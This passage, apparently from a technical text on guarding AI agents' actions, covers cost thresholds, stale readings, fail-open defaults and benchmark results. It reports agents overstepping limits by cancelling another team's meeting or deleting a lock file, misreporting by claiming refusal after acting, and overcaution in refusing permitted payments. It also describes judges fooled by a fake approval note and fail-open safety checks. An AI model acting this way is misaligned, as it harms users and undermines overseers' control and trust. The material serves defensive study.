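Let p be the probability that the predicate will be true at the commit, given everything the guard has read. An unsafe write costs U, a needless block costs B, and correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the call then has an expected cost of (1 − p)U, and blocking it has an expected cost of pB. Allowing is cheaper if

$$(1-p)\,U < p\,B, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{U}{U+B}.$$

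If an unsafe write is 100 times as costly as a needless block, the threshold is 100/101, or 0.990.

The threshold also gives a maximum age for a reading. If relevant changes arrive at random at a rate r, a reading of age a is still good with probability e^(−ra), as in the earlier section on races. The guard can rely on it as long as

$$e^{-ra} > \frac{U}{U+B}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a < \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{B}{U}\right).$$

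| Cost of an unsafe write | Threshold for p | Maximum age, one change a day | Maximum age, one change an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless block | 0.500 | 16 h 38 min | 42 min |
| 10 times as high | 0.909 | 2 h 17 min | 5.7 min |
| 100 times as high | 0.990 | 14 min | 36 s |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.999 | 86 s | 3.6 s |

For costly errors, the maximum age is close to B/(rU), so making the error ten times as costly cuts it to about a tenth.

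Suppose a duplicate refund costs the shop 80 GBP, a needless block costs 5 GBP in staff time and goodwill, and one relevant change arrives per hour. The threshold is 80/85, or 0.941, and the maximum age is 3.6 minutes. The agent's readings from 25 minutes earlier are much too old, but the guard's own readings, a few seconds old, are recent enough.

### What a fresh read is worth

A perfectly reliable read at the commit would prevent both errors, so it is worth up to the expected cost of the better choice without it:

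$$\text{value of the read} = \min\{(1-p)\,U,\; p\,B\}.$$

With the 25-minute-old readings, p is 0.66. Allowing the refund has an expected cost of about 27 GBP and blocking it about 3.30 GBP, so a fresh read is worth up to 3.30 GBP. A query to the payment processor costs a tiny fraction of that. A fresh read is never worth more than B, because the guard can always block instead. Most automatic reads are so cheap that the guard should just make them. The calculation matters more for slow or expensive checks, such as having an employee call the customer's bank.

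Some checks are also unreliable. Suppose a check gives the right answer with probability ρ. If it confirms the predicate, the odds that the predicate is true are multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), and the guard should allow the call if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} > \frac{U}{B}.$$

For p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the left side is 9 × 19 = 171. Checking is pointless if an unsafe write is more than 171 times as bad as a needless block, because the guard should then block the call even after a confirming answer. It is also pointless if an unsafe write is less than 9/19 (about half) as bad as a needless block, because the guard should then allow the call even after a negative answer.

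*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proves that a score for a memory's reliability can't by itself determine whether an agent should act on the memory, check it first or decline. In the paper's example, an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If the stakes are high enough and the available check is unreliable, it should decline without checking. The right choice differs even though the memory is the same in all three cases.

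AMV-Guard estimates the probability that each relevant memory is wrong and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. It was tested three times on each of 600 proposed actions in a simulated environment.

| Method | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Run every check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
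| Fixed choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Running every check wasn't enough, probably because some facts had no check and some checks gave wrong answers. AMV-Guard let every safe action through, but its 0% result doesn't carry over to other settings. In a second environment, where only part of the system was used, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action and about 30% of the safe actions didn't go through.

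One test of AMV-Guard shows a weakness in guards that evaluate one read at a time. Suppose two of the refund's conditions are unknown, each is true with probability 0.9, and the threshold for approval is 0.990. After confirming one condition, the guard would still block the refund because of the other, so neither read seems worthwhile by itself. The guard can approve the refund only after making both reads. In one configuration, AMV-Guard allowed 17% of safe actions when it considered only single checks, and all of them when it could also plan two checks ahead.

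### When the costs and probabilities are unknown

The main objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows p, because an average rate of change may not apply to the orders an agent is about to refund. An error in U matters less. If the true ratio of U to B is between 50 and 200, the threshold is between 0.980 and 0.995, and the maximum age at one change a day is between 7 and 28 minutes, so the guard can use 7 minutes. But if p could be anywhere between 0.9 and 0.999, the rule gives no answer at a threshold of 0.990, and the guard needs a better read or a check inside the write.

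Attackers cause a different problem, because they can change a fact just after the guard has read it. Suppose a share s of requests comes from customers who can always do this. Then p is at most 1 − s, however fresh the reading is, and the guard should allow refunds only if

$$s < \frac{B}{U+B}.$$

With U = 100B, the limit is one request in 101. If fraud is more common than that, no separate read is fresh enough, and the payment processor has to check the condition when it commits the refund.

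Some losses also have no sensible price. At the 0.990 threshold, the guard accepts about one unsafe write in a hundred. That can be treated as a business expense if the write duplicates a refund, but not if it deletes a patient's only medical record. For actions like that deletion, it is better to have a fixed rule that the guard never allows them on an unknown verdict. Even when prices exist, someone has to decide whose losses count. If a shop sets B to its own staff costs, it leaves out the loss to a customer who needed the money that day. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing costs that people set by hand, because a wrong figure changes which actions go through without warning.

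### Failing closed and failing open

A guard also needs a default for when it can't evaluate its predicate, for example because a service is down or its own code has crashed. One argument for failing closed, or blocking the action, is that a refused refund can usually go out later, while a mistaken payment or deletion may be permanent. Failing open, or allowing the action, also lets an attacker bypass the guard just by disabling the check.

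Programs often fail open without anyone having decided that they should. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model and act on the reply. They found 146 cases of fail-open handling across 30 of the systems. One was in an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead.

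Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 cases technically exploitable, and the missing check would have made the attack harder in only one of them. Other protections often made up for the missing check. Agents can also remove a protection themselves. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), they often continued without a security service after it had failed.

A讓guard in front of every action can stop all of them at once, which is the case for failing open. On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud and many services that depend on it failed worldwide because of Service Control, which checks requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had added a new quota check two weeks earlier without proper error handling, and a policy change then triggered the faulty code. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* describes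 a global crash loop that also affected Gmail, Spotify and some Cloudflare services. Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, according to a copy of its report on the status page of Ventrata, a customer.

That is a reasonable choice for a quota, where a failed check might let some customers exceed their limits for an hour. The same default could expose private data if the check controls who may read a document. Under the cost rule, B is very large when a block takes down thousands of services, but U is small for a quota and large for a permission.

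Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reviewed its own failures and decided that its systems should first use the last configuration known to work. It calls this "fail stale". If that isn't possible, the systems should fail open or closed, depending on the product. A refund guard could do the same with the list of authorised agents, provided that the saved list has a maximum age. Otherwise, an agent could still pay refunds days after losing its authority.

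Blocking is sometimes more dangerous than allowing. If a robot arm is pressing on someone and the guard can't confirm the arm's position, refusing the "stop" command could injure the person. With B = 100U, the threshold falls to 1/101, so the guard should allow the command even if the predicate is probably false. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary tasks when state is outdated but approves a few emergency actions in advance. These include stopping, releasing a dangerous force and calling for help, each under its own narrow conditions. The list has to stay short, or an agent could label ordinary actions as emergencies.

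Blocking can also do harm in the middle of a task. If an agent has cancelled a customer's flight and the guard then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. The guard should check the conditions for both steps before it allows the cancellation, and reserve the new seat if the airline's system permits it.

### Whether agents look for missing facts

Developers may want to leave these choices to the agent. EpiSEM-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark that pairs forbidden and permitted versions of each task, also tests whether agents look for a missing fact when they can. For this test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents an audit tool that returns all the hidden facts after one valid query. An agent handled a pair correctly if it used the tool in both versions, then completed the permitted task and did not carry out the forbidden one.

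| Model | Forbidden actions, no audit tool | Forbidden actions, with audit tool | Used the tool | Handled both versions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.0% | 3.0% | 83.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.3% | 15.3% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.7% | 9.3% | 91.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53.7% | 20.3% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 88.3% | 87.7% | 1.7% | 0% |

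The figures for forbidden actions again count a task if any omission led to the action. The other two columns are averages over the omissions, and tool use is measured on the forbidden versions.

The tool made all ten models in the study safer, but only if they used it. In one run, MiMo-V2.5-Flash had to export data about three clients, and it did so without asking for the missing list of clients it was allowed to export. GPT-6 Luna was too cautious. In one case, it learned that an invoice was unpaid and that an earlier payment had been reversed, so it was free to pay. Instead, it asked for confirmation of the supplier's name and stopped. Even with all the facts visible from the start, Luna completed only 51% of the permitted actions.

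Zhang and colleagues tested only the fast versions of the GPT and Claude models, and larger ones may do better. But few real companies have a single tool that returns every missing fact. A guard written in code can make the required read every time, whether or not the agent would have.

### Failed tools and conflicting evidence

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July 2026 on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. A model passes only if it gets both right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. When it shouldn't act, the model has to say so or ask a question rather than stop silently. The table shows the share of pairs that models passed when a tool failed or when two sources contradicted each other.

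| Model | Failed tool | Conflicting evidence | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Average of all 17 models | 56% | 28% | 46% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. In one task, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but the registry lists the 2025 version as approved. A failed tool returns an obvious error, whereas two conflicting readings each look normal on their own. In pairs where the model could do the normal task, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped when a tool failed, but no model stopped more than 53% of the time when the evidence conflicted.

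In the categories where the problem appears during the work, agents had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of the failures, so overlooking it explains only some of them. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved a lasting action, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. If they weighed the harm an unsafe write could do, they would hold back more often on tasks with lasting actions.

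In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents went ahead and then claimed to have refused. A guard or auditor should therefore rely on the record of tool calls instead of the agent's account. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models have since replaced those in the table. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also found that agents sometimes continued without decisive evidence, and that they reacted more to a contradictory claim from the requester than to a missing fact.

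### Agents that notice a conflict and go ahead

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an agent notices a problem. In each of its 268 cases, from September 2026, another task already holds a resource the agent needs, such as a file lock, memory or a meeting room. The agent is technically able to interrupt that task but isn't permitted to. The researchers first confirmed that the agent's task works when the resource is free and runs into problems when it isn't.

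The tests covered 17 models in three coding programs. Agents deliberately interfered with the other task in 57.1% of runs, and in 44.5% they completed their own task while the other one failed. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of interference, at 31.6%. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max needed a room for eight people, cancelled another team's regular meeting to get it and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

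Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the others. Recognising the conflict was therefore a poor safeguard, though it probably didn't cause the interference, since an agent that never runs into the other task has less reason to interrupt it. When agents reported the conflict, they interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of cases and left the decision to the user in 19.4%.

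Xie and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by only about seven percentage points, to roughly half of all runs. They designed every case to contain a conflict, so the rates don't measure how often agents deliberately interfere in ordinary use.

Some agents deleted a lock file that another program was using and carried on, so a reservation protects the refund allowance only if the agent has no permission to cancel it. Similarly, when a guard's checks leave an action in doubt, the guard should block it in a way the agent can't override. In Dip and colleagues' tests of silent tool faults, warnings alone barely helped, but a language model that received the failed checks and could block answers left only 6.1% wrong.

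### What a guard can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?*, from July 2026, proves limits for any guard that decides before an action runs. If the guard always gets correct answers about its predicates and must never interfere with a permitted sequence of actions, it can enforce only rules whose violations become certain at a definite step that it can recognise. "Never refund an order twice" is such a rule, because no later action can undo the violation once the second refund is made.

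A guard that must decide at once can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent proposes the payment, the confirmation may still come, so the guard has to allow the payment. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. The shop could instead require the confirmation before the payment, which a guard can enforce.

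Replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones doesn't let a guard enforce more rules, though it can make its interventions less disruptive. In the theory, asking a person works the same way only if that person never approves a forbidden action.

Many predicates, such as whether a photograph shows a defect, need judgement. A guard that relies on a fallible judge, often a language model, will miss some violations and block some permitted actions. For each rate of missed violations, the information available to the guard sets a minimum rate of needless blocks, which no rule or combination of judges can beat. Adding another model that reads the same stale record can't lower that minimum, but a fresh read can.

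A developer can use past violations to set the judge's threshold so that the expected share of missed violations stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that future violations resemble past ones, and sometimes the judge can meet the limit only by blocking everything. In one test with a 5% limit, all 23 judges had to block everything because the sample was too small. The test had 35 violations and set each threshold using half of them, which is 17 or 18. The method adds one hypothetical missed violation to that half, and one miss in 18 or 19 is already more than 5%. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

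Attackers can undermine the guarantee by changing what the judge reads. A short note claiming that an administrator had approved the request raised the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can make violations indistinguishable from permitted actions, a guard must block everything to catch every violation.

The theory also extends the cost rule to cases where blocking changes what the agent does next. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the call. In the notation used above, the guard should block if

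$$(1-p)\,U - p\,B \ge \Gamma.$$

If a refusal has no later consequences, Γ is zero and the rule doesn't change. Γ is positive if a refused agent tends to try something worse, which makes blocking less attractive. With U = 100B and Γ = 10B, the threshold for allowing the call falls from 0.990 to 0.891. Preventing the worse action is usually better than lowering the threshold, for example by also guarding the other ways to pay a customer.

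In one experiment, a small model worked through 389 tasks that contained attacks, with and without a guard. A strict guard stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was running. A more lenient guard stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. In a larger test, the strict guard cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

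Records of agents running without a guard can't reveal Γ, because they don't show what an agent does after a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves this with two systems that behave identically until a guard blocks the first step. One then stops safely, and the other may propose a new violation. To find out which kind of agent it has, a shop needs to run the agent with the guard on, preferably in a test environment where no money moves.
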